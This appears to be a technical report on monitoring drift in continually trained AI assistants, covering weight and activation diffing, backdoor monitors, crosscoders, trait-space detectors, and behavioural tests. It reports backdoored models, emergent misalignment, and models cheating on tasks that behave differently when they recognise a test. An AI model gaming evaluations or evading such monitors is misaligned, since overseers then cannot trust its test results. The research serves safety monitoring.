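The base averages are calculated from the gains that Paula and colleagues report for each task. Only Gemma finished below its starting point. Its accuracy on central-bank statements fell from 55% to 31% after the science stage alone. Arithmetic training made all three models worse at arithmetic than they were just before it. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the intermediate steps.

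Across all 18 snapshots, higher KL went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). But the correlation was −0.85 in the original order and only −0.29 in the reverse order, and the weaker one could easily be chance. Paula and colleagues therefore consider KL useful for describing drift but not yet for deciding when to intervene. Three standard tasks are a crude substitute for a real person's history. The experiment does show that a short sequence of ordinary updates can do considerable damage, and that the effect of the same data and settings varies greatly between base models.

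### Thousands of models to test

Each private adapter creates a different model, so a test that passes with one user's adapter may fail with another's. The order of training also matters. Gemma finished at 32% in one order and 41% in the other, so two users who supplied the same data in different orders could end up with noticeably different assistants.

For 10,000 users and a test of 500 prompts, one round of testing requires 5 million replies, and each retrained adapter needs testing again. Testing them all also multiplies false alarms. If the operator tests only a random sample of n adapters, and a share p of all adapters has a serious fault, the chance of finding at least one faulty adapter is

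1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one adapter in a thousand is faulty, a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including a faulty one. The operator would have to test about 3,000 to raise the chance to 95%, and would still miss most of the faulty adapters.

Complaints are less likely to reveal a fault in a private adapter than in a shared model. If 1% of the people who encounter a fault report it, a fault that reaches 1,000 users will almost certainly be reported. The same fault in a private adapter has a 1% chance of being reported. Users may also mistake a fault for a limit of the product. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports that OPPU adapters fit a person's past style so closely that the model stops responding to instructions to use a different one. A user who has gradually taught an assistant to stop refusing dangerous requests also has little reason to complain.

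## What do weights and activations reveal when compared with the base model?

Comparing an adapted model with its base model can take much less work than testing its replies. Comparing weights requires no replies, and comparing activations only requires running both models on some text. But researchers have tested most of these comparisons on models they deliberately trained on one narrow subject. A model that learns from its users changes slowly and picks up many things at once, so these results may not apply to it.

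### The size of the delta

The simplest summary of a delta ΔW is its Frobenius norm:

‖ΔW‖ = √(the sum of the squares of all entries of ΔW)

An update that changes two weights by +0.003 and −0.004 has a norm of 0.005, and so does the opposite update, −0.003 and +0.004. If the first made the model slightly more likely to refuse dangerous requests, the second would make it less likely to refuse them.

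In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) studied 38 LoRA adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Some were trained on good replies. For others, Paul swapped the preferred and rejected replies in the training data, so that training favoured harmful answers in one group and unhelpful answers in another. An adapter's norm rose steadily with the number of training steps, whatever answers the training favoured. In a pilot with six adapters, a classifier that used only measures of size did worse than guessing at telling harmful from unhelpful training. In another early test, adapters trained towards harmful answers for 600 steps had norms within 4% of the average for healthy adapters, although their behaviour differed most at that point.

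The norm becomes useful once the operator knows what kind of change has occurred. Among models with adapters trained towards harmful answers, those whose adapters had larger norms complied with more harmful requests (rank correlation about 0.99). For a model that learns from its users, the norm is a rough measure of how much it has been trained. A sudden jump between two snapshots might be worth investigating, but a steady rise could accompany either better coding or weaker refusals.

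### Monitoring the leading directions

Singular value decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues applied to whole tables of weights to reverse edits, can split the delta into components in the same way. When the layer receives an input x, these components change its output by

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + ...

In each component, v determines which inputs the component responds to, u is the direction in which it moves the output, and σ is its strength. If σ₁ is 2 and v₁·x is 0.5, the first component moves the output by 1 along u₁. If v₁·x is 0, it does not change the output.

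Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the directions u to monitor a fine-tuned model:

1. The program computes the delta of two tables in each layer, the output table of the attention part and the last table of the feed-forward part, and keeps the 20 strongest components of each.
2. While the model handles ordinary traffic, the program computes the cosine similarity between every token's activation and every u, and records the lowest and highest values.
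3. If a later text produces a value outside the recorded range, the program flags the text and widens the range to include it.

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions. If n normal texts come from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of having the highest value along a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, which for 1,280 directions is 1% after 256,000 texts. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual text often falls outside several ranges at once. Widening the range to include an attack's values may stop the same attack from raising the alarm again.

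Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the replies to prompts containing the phrase, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal texts. In the ninth, it flagged only 66.67%, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which ordinary users also type. They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. The monitor flagged 91% and 95% of the replies to questions about that subject in two models, but only 36% in the third.

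A backdoor is a favourable case because it makes one sharp change that normal traffic never activates. Drift from live use would show up in normal traffic, so the recorded ranges would include it. The components of a decomposition are also always at right angles to each other, so they may not separate learned behaviours that overlap. If a model has learned a new programming language and also become slightly more willing to write malware, the second change could be spread over several components or fall outside the top 20.

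Zhong and Raghunathan provide some evidence on mixed training. They ran a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and had another model summarize the texts with the most extreme values for each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models, and Qwen did use emoji more often when tested. But none of the summaries for OLMo were about politics, although political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of its training data, which is public. The audit can also find only behaviours that occur in the conversations it uses. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the adapted weights alone, without a base model, the method worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

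Paul's classifier used directions as well as sizes and separated all the adapter types without error, though the test set for healthy versus drifted adapters had only 11 adapters. It failed on adapters built by a different method, rating all of them healthier than every adapter trained on swapped preferences. Those adapters produced only gibberish, so this test may exaggerate the problem. Paul expects drift from ordinary use or mixed training to be harder to classify but did not test it.

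### A model that describes its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) present Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They train one adapter that an operator can add to any model fine-tuned from the same base model. The model can then answer a question about how its weights have changed.

To train the extra adapter, Goel and colleagues picked thousands of topics, such as the NBA basketball league, and for each one trained a small LoRA that makes the model bring up the topic only after a secret code. They then trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models together. For each model, they added the adapter, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the adapter's weights to make the right answer more likely. Because the right answer varies from model to model, the adapter has to use the differences between them. They tested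 it on 100 models with new topics.

In a second experiment, each model learned from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Extra adapter | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
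| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The topic adapter did almost as well when the secret code was an invisible character absent from its training. It also worked on larger updates, including some that changed all the weights, but an adapter trained for one kind of change was useless for the other. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret code, and it failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models. An operator could therefore learn that a model's hidden topic is basketball without learning which code activates it.

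The changes in a model after six months of live use would not share a single topic. To train an adapter to describe them, an operator would need thousands of models with realistic mixtures of changes and a correct description of each. Goel and colleagues think the method needs larger and more varied training data before it can work on models from outside the laboratory. Adding the adapter might also interfere with the changes it is supposed to describe.

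### One delta, infinitely many files

Comparing two LoRA adapters directly can be misleading because different thin tables can produce the same delta. Suppose B is the column (2, 4) and A is the row (3, 1). Doubling B to (4, 8) and halving A to (1.5, 0.5) changes every number in the file but leaves the product BA the same. At higher ranks, any square table G that has an inverse will do:

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A)

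An operator who compared the thin tables of two snapshots could conclude that an adapter had changed when its effect was identical. Multiplying out BA solves this, but gives a table of 16.8 million numbers for a typical layer. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, avoid the large table. They first split each thin table into a part Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small square part R:

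B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

The small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ has the same singular values as BA, and multiplying its singular vectors by Q_B and Q_A gives the directions u and v. For a rank-16 adapter, the program decomposes a 16 by 16 matrix instead of a 4,096 by 4,096 one. In one test this took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 for the direct method. All factorizations of the same delta give the same components once a fixed convention sets the signs, except where singular values are equal.

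Han and colleagues then trained a network to predict an adapter's properties from these components. For adapters trained on school science questions with different settings, its average error in predicting test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.77 to 1.29 points for networks given the raw thin tables. Predicting which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text was much harder, and the network scored 0.61 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The method does not yet cover merged or combined adapters. The science adapters also all came from one dataset, so an operator could not assume the same accuracy for adapters trained on data from thousands of different people.

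### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Activations show what a change in the weights does to a particular text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a base model and a fine-tuned one. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the middle layer:

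δⱼ = the average over all texts of (h_adapted,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

Here h is the list of activations at token j. Differences that depend on the individual text tend to cancel out, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model makes regardless of the text.

They interpreted δ with Patchscope, a tool that turns a list of activations into the words the model most closely associates with it. For δ, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic. They also added a scaled-up δ to the model's activations while it wrote, which produced text resembling the training data. One model, trained on risky financial advice, answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

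To test how informative this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to identify what each of 33 models had been trained on. The models had been trained to state false facts, give harmful advice, play a word-guessing game or express a fondness for cats. When the agent could also ask each pair of base and trained models up to five questions, it identified the general subject for 91% of the trained models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

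These traces seem to be a side effect of narrow training. If every training example is about baking, a constant bias towards baking lowers the loss. When the researchers removed the shift, the models became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

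This is the clearest evidence that a method can work well on narrow fine-tuning and poorly on mixed change. A shared model that learns from thousands of users has a training set more like the mixed one. But when Minder and colleagues compared the final model with a version from before chat training, the traces of narrow training were still readable, so a large, broad change did not hide a later narrow one. A large amount of one-sided data in a single week might therefore still be detectable. A private adapter trained on one lawyer's work is closer to the narrow experiments, but δ would probably reveal mainly that the user is a lawyer.

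### Features that only one model has

A crosscoder is a separate network that breaks the activations of two models down into a common list of features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe how it works. The program runs the same text through both models, turns the two sets of activations into scores for many thousands of possible features, and keeps only the highest scores. It then has to rebuild each model's activations from the features that remain. Every feature i has one direction d for each model, and comparing their lengths shows where the feature matters:

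share in the adapted model = ‖dᵢ,adapted‖ / (‖dᵢ,adapted‖ + ‖dᵢ,base‖)

If the lengths are 0.9 for the adapted model and 0.1 for the base model, the share is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to the adapted model. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. To find out what a feature does, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and add its direction to a model's activations.

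Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model alone. In an artificial test with known differences, this recovered more of them but usually produced more false ones too. They then compared a Qwen model with a Llama model and found several features for Chinese government positions in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. An ordinary crosscoder found only one of these, in a less distinct form.

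Small updates make the bias worse. If a new habit affects one text in a thousand and barely moves the activations, representing it saves almost no error, so the program spends its limited number of features on things both models do all the time. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a second error that measures only the difference between the models:

error = ‖(b − a) − (D_adapted − D_base) z‖²

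Here a and b are the activations of the base and adapted models, D holds the directions of all features for one model, and z contains the scores with the shared features set to zero. The shared features can't reduce this error, so the other features have to account for the change. To make the change easier to find, both models also processed replies that each had generated to general prompts.

Delta-Crosscoder found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models tested, compared with six for an earlier variant and four for an ordinary version. In models trained on harmful advice, one feature increased dangerous suggestions. Strengthening another made the model refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made the model comply with harmful ones. Such a feature could help CodeBot's operator find out whether weaker refusals come from a change in how the model recognizes dangerous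 requests.

To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, and all shares stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test rules out some errors, but two snapshots of a live model would differ in hundreds of harmless ways, and the operator would have to find the harmful difference among them. All ten models had again received narrow training. Jiralerspong and Bricken report a precedent with broader training, in which Anthropic internally compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model's awareness of being tested developed during training.

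The amount of training required is another obstacle. Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million tokens for each pair of models. At Cursor's rate of release, comparing every version with the base model would take about 350 billion tokens a year.

### Measuring drift along seven traits

Trait-space monitoring uses little compute to measure a few chosen features, rather than searching for unknown ones. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues designed it to detect emergent misalignment (*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026). In emergent misalignment, training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects.

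They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait they wrote five instructions that ask for it and five that ask for the opposite, and combined each with 30 questions. This gives 150 sets of activations on each side, taken from one layer of the base model just before it replies. The direction of trait t is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

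dₜ = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

These directions then stay fixed. At each checkpoint k, the program runs 115 neutral prompts through the adapted model, averages the activations at the same place to get h⁽ᵏ⁾, and measures how far the average has moved along each direction:

Δsₜ = h⁽ᵏ⁾·dₜ − h⁽⁰⁾·dₜ

h⁽⁰⁾ is the average for the base model. Dividing by the length of h⁽⁰⁾ puts different models on a common scale. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the base average were (3, 4), the adapted average (2, 4.5) and the direction for harmlessness (0.8, 0.6). The projection would fall from 4.8 to 4.3, a change of −0.5, or −0.1 after dividing by 5.

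A statistical model called a random forest takes the seven numbers and predicts the misalignment rate, which is the share of coherent answers that a judge model rates as clearly misaligned. The monitor raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds 6%. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it separately for four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using four training datasets, and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three others. Of these, 217 were dangerous by the same 6% standard. The monitor missed four of them, or 1.8%, and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones, or 2.0%. Detectors based on other measurements did worse:

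| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along the main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Norm of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Using a separate norm for each layer reduced the misses to 17.1%. The miss rate also depended on which traits the monitor used. With seven traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, it missed 36.9%.

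The main axis is the combination of traits that accounts for most of the drift, 78.6% of the variation in the calibration runs. A model that moves along it mostly becomes less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. Two Llama runs both moved about 0.49 along this axis, but the misalignment rate was 4.0% for the one trained on insecure code and 29.2% for the one trained on subtle misinformation. Only the full set of seven numbers distinguished their drift.

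A further experiment compared training on harmless and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the harmless answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, yet misalignment stayed below 0.5% in all four models. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. This is encouraging for live use, where even a safe model will drift.

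Monitoring 10,000 private adapters on one base model takes 1.15 million prompts per round, without generating any replies. If ten of the adapters are dangerous and the error rates stay the same, the monitor should find nearly all ten but also flag about 200 safe ones. The real number of false alarms might be lower, since all five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous. The monitor gives little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the misalignment rate passed 6%, 16 at the checkpoint where it did, and four later. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide which checkpoints need full behavioural tests.

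The error rates depend heavily on calibration:

- When training changed all the weights instead of a LoRA, a monitor calibrated on LoRA runs missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
- On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed all of them. Recalibrating on the larger model reduced this to 16.4%.
- Rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the misses from 1.8% to 8.8%.
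- For models that were already misaligned at the start, recalibration did not restore reliable results.

Much longer training runs, which most resemble live use, also required recalibration. The seven-trait version became less stable, and a simpler measure of drift combined with the number of training steps worked better. Reinforcement learning, months of mixed harmful and harmless learning, and deliberately hidden behaviour remain untested.

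Calibration also requires examples of misaligned models. Leaving out three datasets of harmful advice raised the miss rate to 7.6%. Also leaving out extreme sports, the only other dataset that made every model misaligned, raised it to 68%. An operator would therefore need to test the behaviour of many snapshots of its own model, including some dangerous ones, before relying on the monitor's threshold.

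## Can behavioural tests show whether a model has drifted?

An operator who wants to know whether an assistant has become more willing to write malware eventually has to ask it for malware and examine the replies. This kind of comparison works on any model that accepts questions, even if the operator can't access its weights or activations. But an unchanged model also gives different replies from one run to the next.

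### Why an unchanged model gives different results

The random choice of tokens can change whether an answer is right. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) gave an unmodified model with 7 billion weights the same 40 hard mathematics and programming problems twice. For 9 of the problems, the model was right in one run and wrong in the other.

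The rounding differences caused by changing server load, the subject of Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, remain even without this randomness. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often these differences matter. They had a small Qwen model choose the next token at 32,640 points, first with one text at a time and then with 32 texts together. The choice changed 62 times, or 0.19%, always where the scores of the top two candidates were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the single-text runs changed nothing, so the batch size was responsible. At that rate, the chance of at least one changed token in a reply of 400 tokens is

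1 − 0.9981⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 53%

In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes. The effect is largest in reasoning models, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

A quick check at a single batch size can miss shifts in a model's scores. With texts of 384 tokens, one model's scores shifted at about half of all positions in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32.

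### Paired questions, null tests and detectable change

Suppose CodeBot refuses 27 of 30 dangerous requests in one month and 25 of 30 in the next. Its refusals may have weakened, or the difference may be chance. If the operator used new questions in the second month, they may simply have been harder to refuse. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing them question by question removes that last possibility. The remaining uncertainty is the standard error:

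SE = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions, and n is the number of questions.

A null test compares two sets of replies from the same version of a model as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero even if the judge model is biased, because a judge that is too lenient is equally lenient with both sets. The spread of the differences shows how much apparent drift noise alone can produce, and an average clearly different from zero reveals a fault in the test. Kaplan measured a difference of −0.05 on a seven-point scale over 220 prompts, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. A second null test used speculative decoding, which in theory leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and exposed two bugs in Kaplan's software.

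The operator also needs to know how small a change the test can detect. By the usual convention, this is the change that the test would find 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × SE

With a standard error of 2 percentage points, the test would usually miss a change of 3 points, so a result of "no significant change" would not mean much. Rare behaviour requires very large samples. To tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, an operator needs about

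2.8² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,000

independent replies from each version.

### A calibrated test for drift

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) applied these methods to drift. The test has three sets of prompts, called batteries. The first has 30 questions on self-interest, which test whether a model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task does not need. The second has 30 questions on oversight, which test whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each question in these two batteries has six wordings, which makes 180 prompts per battery. The third battery has 35 clearly harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

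A separate language model sorts the replies into categories, and hedged answers count as misaligned. The six wordings of each question tend to get similar answers, so the statistics treat the 30 questions, rather than the 180 prompts, as independent.

Kaplan created drift of known strength by training LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, which always answers directly, and for Qwen3.5-9B, whose step-by-step reasoning an operator can switch on or off. Each adapter learned from 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from 0% to 100% across adapters. Kaplan measured drift against the adapter trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of harmful content from that of further training.

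Every version answered each prompt twice. Across 40 set-ups, the two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, in either direction. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, about as many as chance would produce. The table gives the smallest shift, in percentage points, the test would detect 80% of the time. Each row shows the range over two comparisons.

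| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11.1 to 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 21.7 to 23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 19.6 to 20.5 |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers vary little because it gives the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time. In the other two cases, detecting a 5-point shift in self-interest would take 50 to 140 questions. Improving the judge would help much less than adding questions, since the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise.

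### Drift that reasoning hides

With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score hardly moved until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a steady decline. The activation column gives the shift towards power-seeking as a share of the shift at 100% harmful answers, measured with Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space method.

| Harmful share of training | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Shift in activations | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
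|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | 7% | 54% |

At a harmful share of 75%, an operator who tested only with reasoning on could have reported, with a proper margin of error, that any change in self-interest was within about 3 points. With reasoning off, the change was 30 points. The margin of error excludes differences between servers, which shifted the unmodified model's score by up to 3 points. Llama drifted by 19 points at the same harmful share.

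Even a very small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a further experiment at 75%, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the program usually cut the model off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to reduce the drift, from 23 points to 15, but this result is less certain.

Qwen does not appear to have been hiding bad intentions, since at 75% only six of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests either that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. Reasoning also moves every version's score towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see, but that could not explain a 30-point gap. Training on answers that include reasoning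 would help decide between the explanations.

Many operators shorten a model's reasoning or switch it off to save money, so a model that passed its tests with reasoning on could show drift after the settings change. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and with it off.

The activations shifted with the share of harmful training data, but harmless training shifted them too. Training on correct advice alone moved Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then moved it, without making its self-interest answers worse. An operator who compared the adapted model only with the base model could have mistaken this for dangerous drift. Kaplan's remedy is to train a second version without the questionable data for comparison. For a model that learns from users, replaying the log without the suspicious conversations could produce that version.

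Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the context of the unmodified Qwen model. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest score stayed within 1 point of its score with correct exchanges in context, whereas training on only harmful answers had lowered it by 12 points. The comparison is uneven, since the training used 6,000 examples and Kaplan did not repeat the context test with reasoning off.

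### Why the overall average missed the change

Before writing the final questions, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven kinds of behaviour on Qwen with reasoning turned on. After Qwen was trained on only harmful answers, its average score across all seven fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, which is compatible with no change. But its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and its score for oversight by about 16.

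If all seven counted equally and the other five had not changed, the average would have fallen by

(18 + 16) / 7 ≈ 4.9 points

The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the smallest detectable change is about 7.6 points. The test would probably have missed even a fall of 4.9 points. Averaging the two large changes with the results for the five other kinds of behaviour made the overall change smaller than the noise.

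Testing each kind separately makes false alarms more likely. With seven independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. The largest of several noisy changes is also likely to be an overestimate. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for self-interest and oversight. On these, self-interest fell by 12 points, and the shift in oversight was no longer clear when reasoning was turned on.

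### Passing every test and failing after one update

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a fixed model's replies can guarantee how the model will behave after a later update.

They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question x and an answer y that the model must not give. A model f with weights θ is aligned if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

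The model then takes one training step of size α on a set of examples V:

θ₊ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

A model is robust to V if it remains aligned for every step size. According to the theorem, a model can be aligned now without being robust, and no black-box test (one that sees only questions and replies) can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions. This holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions, even when the examples in V are harmless and unrelated to O.

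The reason is that different weights can produce identical replies but respond differently to training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights. One copy has the weights 1 and 1, and another has 0.1 and 10, so both return every input unchanged. If both take one training step of size 0.01 towards the answer 0.9 for an input of 1, with the squared-error loss used earlier, they become

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

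0.09 × 9.9999 ≈ 0.900

The same example moved the second copy about 50 times as far as the first, even though no question asked before the step could have distinguished the two copies.

Bakman and colleagues made fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to show that language models can behave this way. They tested each version before and after one training step on 32 harmless examples. The Llama results cover safe replies to harmful instructions, correct answers to trivia questions, and recall of facts the model was supposed to have forgotten about invented authors.

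| Llama version | Safe replies | Correct trivia answers | "Forgotten" facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the step | 97.5% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, after a step on general instructions | 97.3% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Fragile, before the step | 95.4% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Fragile, after a step on general instructions | 8.5% | 6.2% | 100% |
| Fragile, after a step on a different instruction set | 22.3% | 52.6% | 100% |
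| Fragile, after a step on school mathematics | 92.3% | 54.9% | 0% |

Suppose CodeBot's operator restores a snapshot that passed every test and lets it resume learning. Asking the snapshot more questions beforehand cannot show what the first update will do. The operator could apply a trial update to a copy and test the result, but a trial update on school mathematics would have made the fragile Llama look safe. The theorem does not rule out testing each new version after its update, though this is much harder when the weights change during every request.

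### How often does this happen naturally?

Bakman and colleagues built these models to fail, and they acknowledge that their work does not show that such extreme fragility arises in ordinary training. The ordinary Llama hardly changed after any of the four updates they tried. The ordinary Mistral changed a little more, with safe replies falling from 85.2% to 78.6% after the mathematics step, but they give no margin of error for the scores.

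The fragile language models also differ slightly from the ones in the proof, because their replies before the update do not exactly match those of the ordinary models. A sufficiently thorough test might therefore detect them. Bakman and colleagues answer that whoever builds such a model could train it to pass any fixed set of questions. This matters most to an operator who adapts a base model from an untrusted source.

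Slower versions of the problem do occur unintentionally. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice reduced refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points in Llama. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the Llama result is close to the limit of what the test can detect. Both drops followed training on thousands of examples rather than a single step. Nobody has measured how often a single harmless update drastically changes an ordinary model.

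### When a model recognizes the test

A judge's bias cancels in a comparison if it affects both versions equally. A model's reaction to being tested may not cancel, because training can change it. If b is the rate of some behaviour in real use and t is the amount by which testing raises or lowers it, then

measured change = (b₂ + t₂) − (b₁ + t₁) = (b₂ − b₁) + (t₂ − t₁)

The second bracket could hide real drift or make it appear where there is none.

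*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two model versions on a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts and Fable 5.2 in 34%. After peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. The newer version's apparent improvement was therefore 23 percentage points without that line and 46 with it. The post describes these results as tentative, and they come from a single task.

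A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The line that peralice added hints at the test's purpose, which may be why it had such a large effect on Fable 5.2.

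Models can also become better at recognising tests as a side effect of training. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation as reinforcement learning made them more capable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined two Olmo models at successive stages of training. The base models' activations already differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. The difference became clearer after training on example conversations and then remained stable.

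Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor way to measure whether it recognises tests. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between such mentions and the signal in the activations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so an operator who counted only mentions would have concluded that recognition had declined.

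Kaplan's questions also look like tests, and two judge models rated the resemblance at about 6 out of 7. But the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. Qwen mentioned being tested most often, on 75% of prompts, when its context contained 100 harmful exchanges, and it did not drift in that condition. Kaplan's main result is therefore unlikely to be explained by models recognising that they are being tested, although the experiments did not include a model that hides drift on purpose.

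Operators can try to make tests harder to recognize, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how easily models identify a given test. There may be a limit to how well they can disguise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the dangerous situations evaluators simulate probably do not yet occur in real use, so a model has good reason to suspect a test. Prompts drawn from real conversations are more convincing, but reusing them for later comparisons requires the operator to keep users' data.

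## When should an operator roll back, and to which version?

Once CodeBot's operator has good evidence that the assistant now refuses fewer dangerous requests, the operator can either restore an earlier version or train the current one further to fix the fault. Most of what outsiders know about this choice comes from companies' own accounts of a few incidents.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor updates Composer by reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

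1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and a program turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all the model's weights towards higher reward.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and collects responses to it.

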